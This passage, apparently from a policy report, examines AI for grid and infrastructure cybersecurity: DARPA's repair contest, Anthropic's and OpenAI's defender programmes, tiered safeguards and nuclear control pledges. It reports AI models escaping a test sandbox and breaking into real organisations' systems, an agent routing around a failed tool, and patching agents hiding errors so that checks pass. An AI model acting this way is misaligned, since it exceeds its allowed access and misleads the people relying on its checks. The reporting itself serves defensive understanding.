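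A model like this could help operators respond to an intrusion, though it does not detect intruders. Before disconnecting a suspicious substation, operators could use the model to check whether the rest of the grid would stay up. This use, which Verner did not describe, would depend on the model's accuracy in unusual conditions, where a learned model has the fewest examples, so operators would be wise to check its most important predictions with conventional software.

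### The risks that AI adds to OT

An intruder can also attack the AI software installed to protect a control network. Nine agencies from seven countries, including the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Australia and Britain, addressed this risk in CISA's voluntary guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). Several companies that sell security products for industrial networks contributed to the guidance, but it is fairly cautious about AI and advises operators to consider first whether an established tool would meet their needs.

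| Risk | Recommended remedy | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A connection to the AI gives intruders a new way in | Send data out of the control network, preferably one way | The AI can't act on what it detects |
| The plant changes and the model becomes less accurate | Monitor it, and retrain it on new data | The new data may include an intruder's activity |
| False alarms distract operators or cause shutdowns | Compare false alarms with the number of real events | Real events may be too rare to count |
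| Staff forget how to run the plant by hand | Keep practising, and check the AI against other sensors | Practice takes time that automation was meant to save |
| The AI fails or gives dangerous output | Return to conventional automation or manual control | Somebody must notice the failure in time |

The clearest of these remedies is one-way transfer, in which a device physically allows data to flow only outwards. A detector can then examine a copy of the traffic without giving anyone a route back in. This also prevents the detector from responding automatically, which the agencies would mostly consider an advantage. They advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a human is in the loop, because problems can grow before anyone notices them.

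Waiting for human approval can delay the defence too long when an attack is fast. In Poland, the attackers apparently used automated scripts to disable one device after another, and a person who had to approve each defensive step would have fallen behind. Utilities could approve a few narrow actions in advance, such as blocking changes to device software outside planned maintenance, and still require human approval for anything that affects the power supply.

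CISA and its partners are most sceptical about language models, which "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT because they can invent plausible but false information. The agencies see more of a role for these models on the business side, working with data exported from the control network. The models would then not control machinery directly, but an intruder who obtained the collected diagrams and readings could see where an attack would do the most damage.

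AI can be unreliable for attackers too. CERT Polska thinks a language model probably wrote part of the program used against the Polish manufacturer. That part overwrote only some of each file, apparently to save time, but the way it did this was slower than overwriting the whole file.

### The European rules

The European Union's AI Act requires some of this caution. It classifies an AI system as high-risk if its maker intends it as a safety component in the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water, or in the operation of road traffic or critical digital infrastructure. Makers of high-risk systems must manage known risks, keep logs, test for accuracy and security, and design the system so that people can oversee and override it. They must also make overseers aware of automation bias.

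These duties would not cover most of the detectors described here, because the Act's preamble excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity from its definition of safety components. A program that only flags suspicious traffic is therefore not covered, though one that protects a boiler by controlling its pressure probably is. A product that detects intruders and then shuts down machinery to prevent an accident is harder to classify, and it could cause more harm than either of these.

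The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt until their makers change the design significantly. Since OT often stays in service for decades, some utilities could be running exempt systems well into the 2040s.

A separate EU law, NIS2, requires operators of essential services to report significant cyber incidents. The smaller Polish plant shows a gap in that approach, because its staff did not know they had suffered a cyber incident. CERT Polska now urges companies to report unexplained failures too, which, according to The Record, goes well beyond what NIS2 requires.

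## DARPA's contest for software that finds and repairs flaws

Besides watching for intruders, defenders can repair the software flaws intruders might use. From 2023 to 2025 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for systems that find and repair flaws. The targets were open-source programs (ones whose code anyone can read) used by power companies, hospitals and banks. Seven of the 42 entrants reached the final. The rules of the final prohibited human interaction, according to Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that came second.

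### From a generated input to a tested patch

Team Atlanta, a group of researchers from Georgia Tech, Samsung and two Korean universities, won with a system called ATLANTIS. The paper *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a process that begins with fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of altered inputs and watching for crashes. If an image viewer reserves memory for a picture 100 pixels wide, but a damaged file contains 200 pixels per row, the viewer may write the extra data over other parts of its memory. An attacker who controls that data can sometimes take over the program. ATLANTIS compiles the program with extra checks, called sanitizers, that stop it as soon as it makes such a mistake.

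Programs that require a strict file format reject most randomly altered files before they reach the faulty code. ATLANTIS therefore also uses language models to read the code, look for suspicious places and write short scripts that generate suitable inputs. The fuzzers then alter those inputs further.

When an input causes a crash, ATLANTIS reruns the input in a copy of the organisers' test environment. If the task is to check a recent change to the code, it also confirms that the older version does not crash on the same input. It then compares the list of functions that were running at each crash, to avoid reporting the same flaw more than once.

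ATLANTIS sends confirmed crashes to several patching agents built on different language models. Each agent searches the code for the cause and proposes a change. ATLANTIS then recompiles the program with the patch, checks that the input no longer crashes it, and runs the project's own tests to see whether the rest still works. It submits the first patch that passes. Using several agents helps because their results vary. In one of the team's trials, one agent produced passing patches for all 34 flaws and another for 33, but in the next trial the first patched 17 of 22 and the second 20.

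Kim and colleagues call a patch that passes these checks "plausible" rather than correct. An agent can stop a crash by deleting the feature that caused it or by adding code that hides the error, and the project's tests may still pass.

### Results of the final

The final ran for about 143 hours in the summer of 2025. The organisers had planted 63 flaws, most of them modelled on past flaws, in real programs. The table compares the results with those of the semi-final, using figures from DARPA (2024) and DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025).

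| | Semi-final, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Planted flaws patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |

Early reports of the final gave the results as 77% of planted flaws found and 61% repaired, based on the organisers' initial count of 70 flaws. The systems analysed 54 million lines of code and took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch.

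The percentages combine the results of all seven teams' systems, and no power company would run them all at once. Team Atlanta's system found 43 flaws by itself. The improvement since 2024 is also hard to interpret because the programs and the rules changed. According to *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a system in the semi-final had to find a flaw itself before it could score for patching it, which disadvantaged systems that were better at patching. The final removed that requirement.

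CyberScoop reports that the systems patched 11 of the 12 real flaws in Java but none of the six in C. Zhang and colleagues later reported higher totals of 25 real flaws found and 12 patched. The failures in C matter more for the grid because manufacturers write much of the software inside relays and controllers in C or the related language C++.

DARPA puts the average cost at about $152 per task. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts any successful crash, patch, assessment of a bug report or bundle of these as a task, so the average is not the cost of a repair. The presentation gives total spending of $359,000, which implies about 2,360 successes, but Zhang and colleagues count fewer than 600 submissions, including incorrect ones, after removing duplicates. The average may include duplicates, since one team produced more than 1,200 crashing inputs for a single flaw. Team Atlanta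 spent $103,300 on computing and language models and submitted 31 correct patches, or about $3,300 per patch. That is still cheap compared with weeks of an expert's time, but it excludes the cost of building the system.

### Why wrong patches lost points

The organisers based scores on how much work a submission would save or create for the people who maintain the software. A patch earned up to six points and a crashing input up to two, though late submissions could earn as little as half. Teams could also submit a bundle linking a patch to the crash it fixed, which earned up to seven points if correct and could lose up to seven if incorrect.

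A multiplier then reduced a team's score on each program according to *r*, the share of its submissions that were correct. The values that Zhang and colleagues give fit this formula:

multiplier = 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴

A team that was right 90% of the time lost almost none of its score, while one that was right 50% of the time lost 6% and one that was right 40% of the time lost 13%. This allowed some experimentation but discouraged teams from submitting every patch their systems could produce. Software maintainers were already receiving too many unchecked submissions. *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended its rewards for bug reports after unconfirmed AI-written ones overwhelmed its reviewers.

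The penalty moved Theori, a team of AI researchers and security professionals, from second place to third, which cost it $1.5 million in prize money. Theori had been seven points ahead of Trail of Bits and finished almost nine behind. Only 32% of its patches were correct, but it lost only about 7% of its score, far too mild a penalty to reflect the harm a wrong patch could do to a power company.

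### Full disks and misleading tests

Many of the contest's failures had little to do with AI. Zhang and colleagues, several of whom belonged to Team Atlanta, had access to the organisers' records and concluded that reliability explained most of the gap in scores. Two strong systems performed worse after receiving Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, probably because the compiled files took up about a terabyte of disk space. Another system stopped when the machine that assigned its tasks ran out of memory. The team 42-b3yond-6ug had the second-highest score for finding flaws but lost most of its points for patches because of a bug in its submission software.

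To separate ability from reliability, Zhang and colleagues tested simpler methods on the same 63 flaws under laboratory conditions. Ordinary fuzzing found 30 of the 40 flaws in C but only four of the 23 in Java, where inputs often had to satisfy more complicated rules. Six of the seven contest systems each found between seven and 16 flaws that fuzzing missed, and the researchers attribute most of this advantage to language models. But they estimate that a system reliably applying the simpler methods would have finished in the top three.

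Wrong patches are a harder problem. Claude Code, a general-purpose programming agent, produced 53 patches that passed every automatic check in these tests, but human experts judged 20 of them wrong, along with 26 of the 57 from a simpler agent. The two highest-placed contest systems did better, with 16% and 21% of their patches wrong. Shellphish, which fuzzed each patched program for another five minutes before submitting, had all 11 of its patches accepted, but 11 is too few to rule out an error rate of 20%.

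Some of the wrong patches would be easy to miss in use. One stopped an image library from crashing but made it produce the wrong colours at the edges of pictures. Another stopped an endless loop by limiting the number of repetitions, without removing the cause. A protection relay with a similar mistake might run normally for years, then open a breaker too late during a short circuit.

### The released tools in 2026

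DARPA required the finalists to publish their systems so that others could use them. More than six months after the final, Chin and colleagues found the systems "largely unusable outside their original teams". One of them, ATLANTIS, needed more than 20 virtual machines in a cloud environment that the organisers had since shut down. Four of the seven teams had provided a version or guide for running their system locally.

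Chin and colleagues, who include members of Team Atlanta, built a common platform called OSS-CRS and moved the main bug-finding parts of ATLANTIS to it. They ran these on a single machine for up to 24 hours per project, with a $50 limit on language-model fees each time. In eight open-source projects, they found 10 previously unknown bugs, three of them serious. A person reviewed every patch before the team sent it to the maintainers. When the paper appeared in March, maintainers had fixed three of the bugs, confirmed one, and not yet responded about the other six.

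In April the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group within the Linux Foundation, took in the platform (Diecks, *From AIxCC to OpenSSF*, 2026). Georgia Tech (2026) says the aim is to standardise the contest systems and make them usable outside the contest. Some teams had already applied their systems to widely used software. OpenSSF's podcast *What's in the SOSS?* (2026) reports flaws found in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and in CUPS, a printing system.

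OSS-CRS works only on projects that already have a harness, a small program that passes test inputs to the code. This excludes much of the software closest to grid equipment. In the final, the organisers left five tasks unscored because the tasks had no harness. Two of them involved FreeRTOS, an operating system for small embedded devices, and lwIP, which handles network connections on such devices. Newer general-purpose models, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, may make harnesses easier to write, but the contest did not test this.

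### Evidence that others can check

A crash is much better evidence than a missile warning or a network alarm, because anyone with the program and the input can reproduce it. ATLANTIS's surviving logs list 1,003 candidate inputs, of which 118 (about 12%) passed verification, but the failures used only computing time. Zhang and colleagues report that none of the 43 crashing inputs counted in Team Atlanta's score was wrong. A language model can therefore report nonexistent flaws fairly often and still be useful, as long as the system tests each report before a person has to read it.

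Nobody can test a missile warning this way. Rerunning the software on the same satellite data would produce the same answer, right or wrong, and independent evidence may arrive too late. Replaying suspicious network traffic would show that it was unusual, but not whether an intruder sent it.

A reproducible crash proves that a flaw exists, but not that an attacker could use it to take control or that the program has no other flaws. All seven systems missed nine of the planted flaws. The organisers knew about those nine only because they had planted them, and in ordinary software nobody knows how many flaws remain.

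This kind of fuzzing also misses weaknesses that never cause a crash. The intruders in Ukraine in 2015 used stolen passwords and the operators' own software, and those in Poland used default passwords. A controller that obeys any well-formed command is working as its designers intended, so a fuzzer would not flag this behaviour.

### From a patch to a repaired substation

A 45-minute repair may save a power company very little time, because the company still has to test each update and wait for a planned outage. If the patch is for an open-source networking library inside a relay, the manufacturer must first add it to the relay's firmware (the software built into the device) and test the result.

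Suppose the manufacturer takes 90 days, the company's tests take 30, and outages come once a year, for an average wait of about 180 days. The repair then reaches the substation about 300 days after the patch is written. If people would have needed three weeks to write the patch, automating that step shortens the whole process by only about 6%.

Faster discovery can also leave more known flaws waiting for repair:

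average number waiting = flaws found per year × average wait in years

If researchers find four flaws a year in the relay's software and each fix waits 300 days to be installed, about three fixes are waiting at any time. If AI finds ten times as many flaws, the number rises to about 33. The company can install many fixes during one outage, but until then attackers can compare the old and new versions of the open-source code to identify the flaws. Finding flaws faster therefore makes slow installation more dangerous, but defenders still have reason to look for them because attackers can run the same published tools.

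Most grid equipment also runs closed firmware, so the power company can't search its source code or repair it. The manufacturer can do both, so it may be the best user of these systems. Systems in DARPA's earlier Cyber Grand Challenge, which ended in 2016, repaired compiled programs without their source code, but on a simplified operating system built for the contest. Even if a power company could repair a relay's firmware that way, the relay might accept only updates signed by its manufacturer.

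If the manufacturer has gone out of business, there may never be an official patch. The company operating the device can isolate it, replace it, or block the dangerous kind of message at a firewall. Engineers can also send an input that crashes the device to a spare relay in a laboratory to learn whether that model is vulnerable, then check that the firewall stops the input. They should not try this on a relay in service, since a crash could leave part of the grid unprotected.

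Power companies can benefit sooner from using these tools on control-centre servers, which often have a backup that can take over during an update. They could also require manufacturers to run the tools on new relays before delivery, when a repair does not have to wait for an outage.

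## Frontier AI models offered to infrastructure operators in 2026

The teams in DARPA's contest spent two years building systems for one task. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a general-purpose model, Claude Mythos Preview, and claimed that AI could now beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The company gave access only to selected organisations that maintain important software, through a scheme called Project Glasswing. OpenAI runs a similar scheme called Daybreak, and by the end of the summer both companies were dealing directly with American utilities. Both offer frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models available at the time. The models' ability to find flaws is as useful to attackers as to defenders.

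### What power companies received

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 with 11 partners, including Microsoft, Google, Cisco and the Linux Foundation (Anthropic, 2026). None of the partners was a power company. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. According to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the new group included organisations from the power and water industries, and each new member had to meet security requirements before it received the model.

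Duke Energy and other American utilities spent months asking the government and Anthropic for the strongest models and got them only in late summer, according to Infobae's *Eléctricas de Estados Unidos usan la IA Mythos de Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report. They are testing the models and fitting them into their existing defences but have announced no results. Utilities may also benefit indirectly. Dragos, whose monitoring software Littleton used, joined Glasswing and runs Mythos Preview on its own products, so all its customers benefit when it repairs a flaw in them.

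In October, Anthropic (2026) announced a Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, which offers models, on-site engineers and threat research to the people who protect operational technology (OT). Anthropic acknowledged in the announcement that Glasswing has not yet achieved "a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". A separate fund offers up to $15 million in credits to smaller public bodies. StateScoop reports that smaller state, local and tribal governments can apply for up to $100,000 each, and that some places may go to special districts that support power and water. If every recipient got the maximum, the full fund would cover 150 of them.

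### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Between April and July, Glasswing's members found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in software they maintain themselves, by Anthropic's count. Anthropic found another 5,500 in open-source programs by October, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). More than 33,000 of the total were rated high or critical. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* adds that the members' figure comes from only 33 organisations, and that developers had released more than 9,300 patches. That is about seven patches for every 100 flaws, although one patch can fix several.

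According to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, because so few members answered its survey. That may be right, but members with impressive results probably had more reason to answer. Outsiders can't check the estimate because the flaws are in the members' own code.

Outsiders can check more of the open-source work because Anthropic publishes a ledger of it. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, has followed the ledger since it appeared. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) gives the September figures, and *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports Garrity's figures for November.

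| | September 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws Anthropic claims | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Entries in the public ledger | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Duplicates | 2 | 1,654 |
| With maintainers, not marked as fixed | 2,096 | 4,866 |
| Fixed | 202 | 217 |

Timing partly explains the low number of fixes. Anthropic added 4,613 of the November entries after the September count, and maintainers usually get 90 days before a flaw becomes public. But the ledger gained only 15 fixes in two months when maintainers already had about 2,100 flaws to repair, which is harder to explain. Some projects repair flaws without announcing it, so the ledger probably misses some fixes. However, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) had already acknowledged in May that some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. It also reported that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on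 average, but that average covers only completed repairs, and maintainers had by then patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them.

The quality of the reports is also in dispute. By May, independent security firms and Anthropic had checked 1,752 flaws that the model rated as serious. They confirmed 1,587 (91%) as real, but only 1,094 (62%) as serious. Anthropic later claimed that 94.2% of its findings were real, which Garrity questioned because of the withdrawals and duplicates. The two positions may be compatible. If duplicates count as real flaws and only withdrawn entries count as mistakes, 94.3% of the entries in the November ledger were real. But maintainers still have to read duplicates, and if these are counted as useless along with the withdrawn entries, 28% of the ledger was useless.

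Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, had a worse experience. Of the 34 reports from Anthropic that he had examined by November, 19 described no vulnerability and six described minor ones. Part of the reason may be that people have searched curl's code for flaws for many years, so it probably contains fewer than an average program. If a detector is equally good on both, a larger share of its reports on curl will be wrong. Anthropic had also begun sending unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for everything.

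Mythos Preview found a confirmed flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. The flaw would have let an attacker pass off a fake website as genuine. The library's developers have fixed it, but a manufacturer that builds the library into grid equipment must still issue its own update, which faces the delays already described for relays.

Companies fix vulnerabilities faster when the code is their own. Anthropic reports that customers of another of its products, Claude Security, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. This strengthens the case for giving such tools to grid equipment manufacturers.

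### OpenAI's offer to utilities

OpenAI's Daybreak scheme, which started in 2026, has two levels. Daybreak Blue supports common defensive work with OpenAI's mainline models, and Daybreak Red gives approved organisations specialised models for more sensitive work. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reports that 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using the scheme by 3 September. On that day OpenAI pledged $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support, which it wants defenders to use within six months. Water systems and grid operators are among those given priority.

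OpenAI has not published a count of the flaws that Daybreak found or fixed, so its results cannot be compared with Anthropic's published figures. It does describe one case, in which it offered states and utilities affected by attacks on American water systems up to $1 million in free credits, along with access and technical help. It reports that teams used these to review code and settings, develop patches and confirm fixes while water service continued.

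OpenAI's talks with power companies began on 20 July, according to *Sam Altman pitches utilities on AI grid defense* (Mak, 2026). That month OpenAI hosted the security chiefs of a dozen large utilities in San Francisco. A second gathering in early September drew participants from 40 states and the District of Columbia, whose companies serve more than half the US population. This figure covers utilities that came to a meeting, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* points out, so it does not show how many use the models. The week after the September gathering, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pitched Daybreak to executives from Duke, Exelon, Southern and NextEra.

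Cost is a particular problem for these companies. John McCarrick, OpenAI's head of energy policy, told Mak that utilities "cannot decide to spend a lot of money on technology". An American utility with private shareholders usually can't raise its prices whenever its costs rise, because a state regulator sets them at intervals after reviewing which costs are reasonable. If a utility starts paying $2 million a year for an AI service three years before the next review, its shareholders may have to absorb $6 million. Regulators also let utilities earn a return on capital investments such as transformers, but usually not on running expenses such as subscriptions. A six-month subsidy delays this problem, but the utility must still pay staff to check the model's findings.

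OpenAI launched the Grid Protectors Program on 2 November. *Introducing the Grid Protectors Program* describes plans for the company's future data centres to use less electricity when the grid is under strain, for example in a cold snap. This could help prevent shortages but, despite the program's name, it will not detect intruders.

Very large data centres may also need defending, because an attacker who could make several of them stop or resume work together might upset the grid's balance of supply and demand. According to Mak, the agenda of Altman's September meeting included the effect of data-centre security on the grid.

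### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, provides some evidence about Mythos that is independent of its developer. The institute runs two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model attempts a multi-step attack. One represents an industrial control system. Anthropic reports that by May 2026 Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete both ranges.

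This supports Anthropic's claim that the model is unusually capable, because completing a whole attack requires more than finding a single flaw. But nobody was defending the ranges, so the model could try one thing after another without anyone noticing its failures. Suppose an attack takes 30 steps, each with a 5% chance of setting off an alarm that somebody investigates in time. Even if the model never made a mistake, only 21% of attacks (0.95³⁰) would get through unnoticed, but all of them would count as successes on an undefended range.

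Simulated networks may also leave out things that limit an attack's effects, such as protection relays that act independently and operators who can run equipment by hand. But some real networks are easier to attack than a well-built range, and for utilities with such networks an undefended range is fairly realistic. Nobody seems to have been watching the control networks in Ukraine in 2015, and the intruders in Poland found factory passwords still in use.

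The ranges also measure only what an attacker can do. To learn whether Glasswing or Daybreak protects a grid, researchers would have to give defenders the same model and count how many attacks they stop and how often they mistakenly interrupt normal operation.

In the summer of 2025, researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, built software that let an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, re-create attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant. Defenders re-create attacks to see which ones their alarms miss, then change the defences and run the same attack again. PNNL estimates that re-creating an attack took three hours instead of several weeks, according to Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure*. At three hours per exercise, a team could repeat one after every important change, rather than running about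 17 a year at three weeks each.

The estimate is not a measured comparison with human experts, and Anthropic does not say whether the three hours include building the software around the model. In one run, a tool the researchers had supplied failed, and Claude found another way to reach its goal. That is useful in an exercise, but it also means removing one tool may not stop an agent.

A model could also help a utility sort through alarms. POWER, a trade magazine for the electricity industry, repeats a claim by Amazon's cloud business that AI cut the time its engineers spend analysing logs from six hours to seven minutes, which is about 50 times faster. In the earlier example of a control network with 10,000 false alarms a day, the same speed-up would cut checking time from more than 800 hours to about 17. Amazon sells such services, and its own logs may be easier to analyse than those from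 a mixture of old substation equipment. The time saved would matter little if the model dismissed the one alarm in 1,000 that was real.

### Who gets the strongest models

In October Anthropic merged Glasswing into a programme with three levels of access. Anthropic tested its safeguards on Claude Opus 5.5 by running ten exercises five times each, all of which require a model to plan and carry out a multi-stage attack. The table combines the rules and results that Help Net Security and CNA report.

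| Access | Who can have it | What it permits | Attacks completed in 50 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Any customer | Code review; searching one's own source code for flaws | 0 (all blocked at the first prompt) |
| Defense | Security teams, infrastructure operators, some individuals | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | 4 (the other 46 blocked) |
| Red Team | Organisations only | Authorised tests that imitate attackers | 34 (none blocked) |
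| Specialized | A few organisations, vetted with the US government | Tests of power grids, flight systems and similar | Not reported |

The model completed 68% of the attacks with Red Team Access, so the safeguards, not a lack of skill, stop it at the lower access levels. A criminal would gain much less from a stolen Defense Access login than from a stolen Red Team login. However, Anthropic ran these tests itself, and they measure only complete attacks. An attacker might still get some help from smaller requests that look harmless.

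The restrictions also limit defenders. A utility with Defense Access can use the model to investigate an intrusion, but the model will rarely rehearse a whole attack on the utility's network. The utility needs Specialized Access to test the systems that control a grid. The US government therefore has a say in whether a foreign grid operator may use the model to test its own equipment. General access covers source code that the customer owns, but utilities seldom own the code in their relays.

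Members must also normally let Anthropic retain data so that it can check for misuse. A utility that gives the model its network diagrams may therefore leave Anthropic with a copy of diagrams that an attacker would want. Anthropic plans to let eligible companies keep the data in cloud systems they control.

Small utilities have the most to gain from outside help but are the least able to use it. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) reports that infrastructure organisations have long lacked the money, staff and time to improve their defences. Cybersecurity Dive quotes a description of state and local governments as "among the most targeted and least resourced organizations in the country". CISA would normally take a leading role in working out how a model like Mythos could help them. But Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's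 response to Mythos* (2026) reports that the Trump administration had slashed CISA's funding and staff and proposed further cuts. The model companies have therefore taken on part of the job, including choosing which organisations to help.

An operator's size is a poor guide to whether it needs protection. Volt Typhoon broke into Littleton's utility, which was small. Anthropic initially chose organisations whose software many others depend on. This is a sensible way to protect the most people with a limited number of places, but it doesn't help a town whose main weakness is an old password.

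The argument for restricting access is that it gives defenders time. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models comparable to Mythos within six to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. A utility that received Mythos at the end of August would have a lead of three to nine months. In the earlier example, a repair took about 300 days to reach a relay, so a flaw found on the first day could still be unrepaired when the lead ended.

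A head start on attackers is more useful for software that its owners can update quickly. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. A utility could use the time to update its control-centre servers and isolate the equipment it can't yet repair. It would also have to guard its list of unrepaired flaws, because anyone who stole it could use it to plan an attack.

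### Agents that broke into real systems

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in three incidents a Claude model gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Meta reported a similar case, according to Mak.

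In the Anthropic incidents, the model's instructions described an exercise on a simulated network and stated that it had no internet access. The isolation had failed, so the model did have access. An agent can therefore do real harm while carrying out its assigned task, and training it to be more obedient would not be enough to prevent that.

Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000. If 200 organisations each gave an agent 100 tasks a day, the same rate would produce an incident every two or three days. The actual rate would probably be lower, because the tests asked the model to break into something, whereas most of a utility's tasks would be harmless. But a utility that uses an agent to test its defences is also asking it to break into something. Its practice network may also closely copy the live one, including the machines' names, which would make it hard for an agent to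 notice that it had reached the wrong network.

Human security testers make such mistakes too, and unlike an agent, they don't leave a complete record of every step. But an agent works faster, and many copies of it can make the same mistake at the same time. The safest limits are therefore ones that don't depend on the agent's judgement. A utility can run it on a network with no connection to the live grid, run it on spare equipment, or give it data that flows only one way, out of the control system. An agent confined like this can find flaws and analyse alarms, but it can't stop an attack in progress.

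### Intrusions between nuclear powers

The consequences could be more serious if an agent broke into a foreign power company during a crisis. The victim would find an intruder working from an American company's computers and might not believe it was an accident. Anthropic's earliest incident happened in April, but the company found it only in the review that followed OpenAI's disclosure in July, so for about three months nobody could have explained it to the victim.

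Ben Buchanan argues in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017) that even deliberate intrusions are easy to misread. A state that wants the option of a cyberattack in wartime must break into the target beforehand, because finding a way in can take months. A state that only wants to defend itself also has reason to break into foreign networks, to learn what tools a rival is preparing and whom it plans to attack. Both need the same access, and an intruder who came to watch can later decide to do damage. A government that discovers an intruder therefore tends to assume the worst and respond with intrusions of its own, which frighten the other side.

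James Acton, a nuclear policy scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, applies a related argument to nuclear forces in *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018). Many systems that serve nuclear forces also serve conventional ones. American warning satellites, for example, detect both intercontinental missiles and the shorter-range missiles that threaten troops. In a conventional war, an enemy could have good reason to disable those satellites so that its conventional missiles got through. The United States might conclude that the enemy was preparing a nuclear strike.

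Acton describes other ways such an attack could lead to escalation. The victim might fear that it was losing the ability to limit the damage from a nuclear attack, or to control its own nuclear weapons, and act while it still could. The attacker need not intend any of this, and might not know that the system it attacked had a nuclear role. A cyberattack is especially easy to misjudge because malware can spread beyond its target and the victim may need weeks to work out what the malware does.

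Neither argument is based on a case in which a cyberattack led to nuclear war or came close. The attacks on energy systems in Ukraine and Poland caused no publicly known nuclear alert. Governments have been finding foreign spies in their networks for decades, and have usually responded by protesting or quietly removing them. The danger that Buchanan and Acton describe is greatest in a war or grave crisis between nuclear powers, and few of those have occurred since cyberattacks became common.

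AI could make such misreadings more likely by improving detection. A government might install a better detector on its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) networks during a crisis and find an intruder the next day. The intruder may have been there for years before the discovery, as Volt Typhoon was in some American networks.

Finding a foreign intruder in a network is weaker evidence of a coming attack if intruders are often there anyway. As an invented example, suppose that the chance of a coming attack is 1 in 1,000, and that an intruder is present 90% of the time when an attack is being prepared. If intruders are also present half the time when no attack is being prepared, then by Bayes' rule finding one raises the chance of attack to only about 0.2%. If officials wrongly believe that intruders are present only 1% of the time when no attack is being prepared, they will put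 the chance at about 8%. A government could reduce this error by searching its networks in quiet years to learn what ordinary spying looks like.

Automatic responses are riskier in NC3 than in a power grid. A program that disconnects a suspicious computer could cut a line that carries missile warnings or orders. Officers who lost contact with a warning site in a crisis would have to decide whether the cause was their own software, a broken part or the start of an attack. Under the earlier rule for disconnecting equipment, the program would need to be almost certain before it acted, because wrongly disconnecting a computer would do so much harm.

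A government runs much less of this risk when it searches its own software for flaws, because it need not enter anyone else's network. The model would have to run on isolated government computers because the code is secret, and engineers could test each repair before installing it. Rivals might still object to schemes like Glasswing. American companies are collecting thousands of unrepaired flaws in software used around the world, and Washington helps decide who gets the strongest models, so a rival government may suspect that American intelligence agencies see the flaws before the repairs arrive. Faster repairs would weaken that suspicion, because a flaw is of little use for spying once it is fixed.

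## Commitments on human control of nuclear weapons, and the limits suppliers set

No American system described so far can launch a nuclear weapon by itself, and several governments have promised that a machine will never make that decision. The wording of these promises varies, which matters most for warning systems, because they influence a launch decision without making it.

### What governments have promised

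The United States put its commitment to human control of nuclear weapons in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which a new administration can rewrite. Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire, former US officials who worked on nuclear policy, explain where the commitment came from in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*. McGuire suggested it at the White House in mid-2021. Defense Department officials thought it was a strange thing to promise, and he believes it got into the review almost because they had more pressing things to argue about.

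| Commitment | What people are to control | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | "a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing" presidential decisions to start or end nuclear use | Executive policy |
| Britain and France, 2022 | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" | National policy |
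| Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, November 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Matching statements, not a treaty |
| US defence authorisation act for 2025 | AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions | A policy statement in law, with no penalty attached |
| UN resolution 80/23, December 2025 | "human control and oversight" of nuclear command, control and communications systems | Not binding |

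Vaddi, who spent part of his time in government seeking the Chinese statement, thinks the American and Chinese governments showed a shared intention by publishing the same sentence in their separate accounts of a meeting. He doesn't call this an agreement. The sentence is much narrower than the American one of 2022, because it covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the information on which a leader bases that decision.

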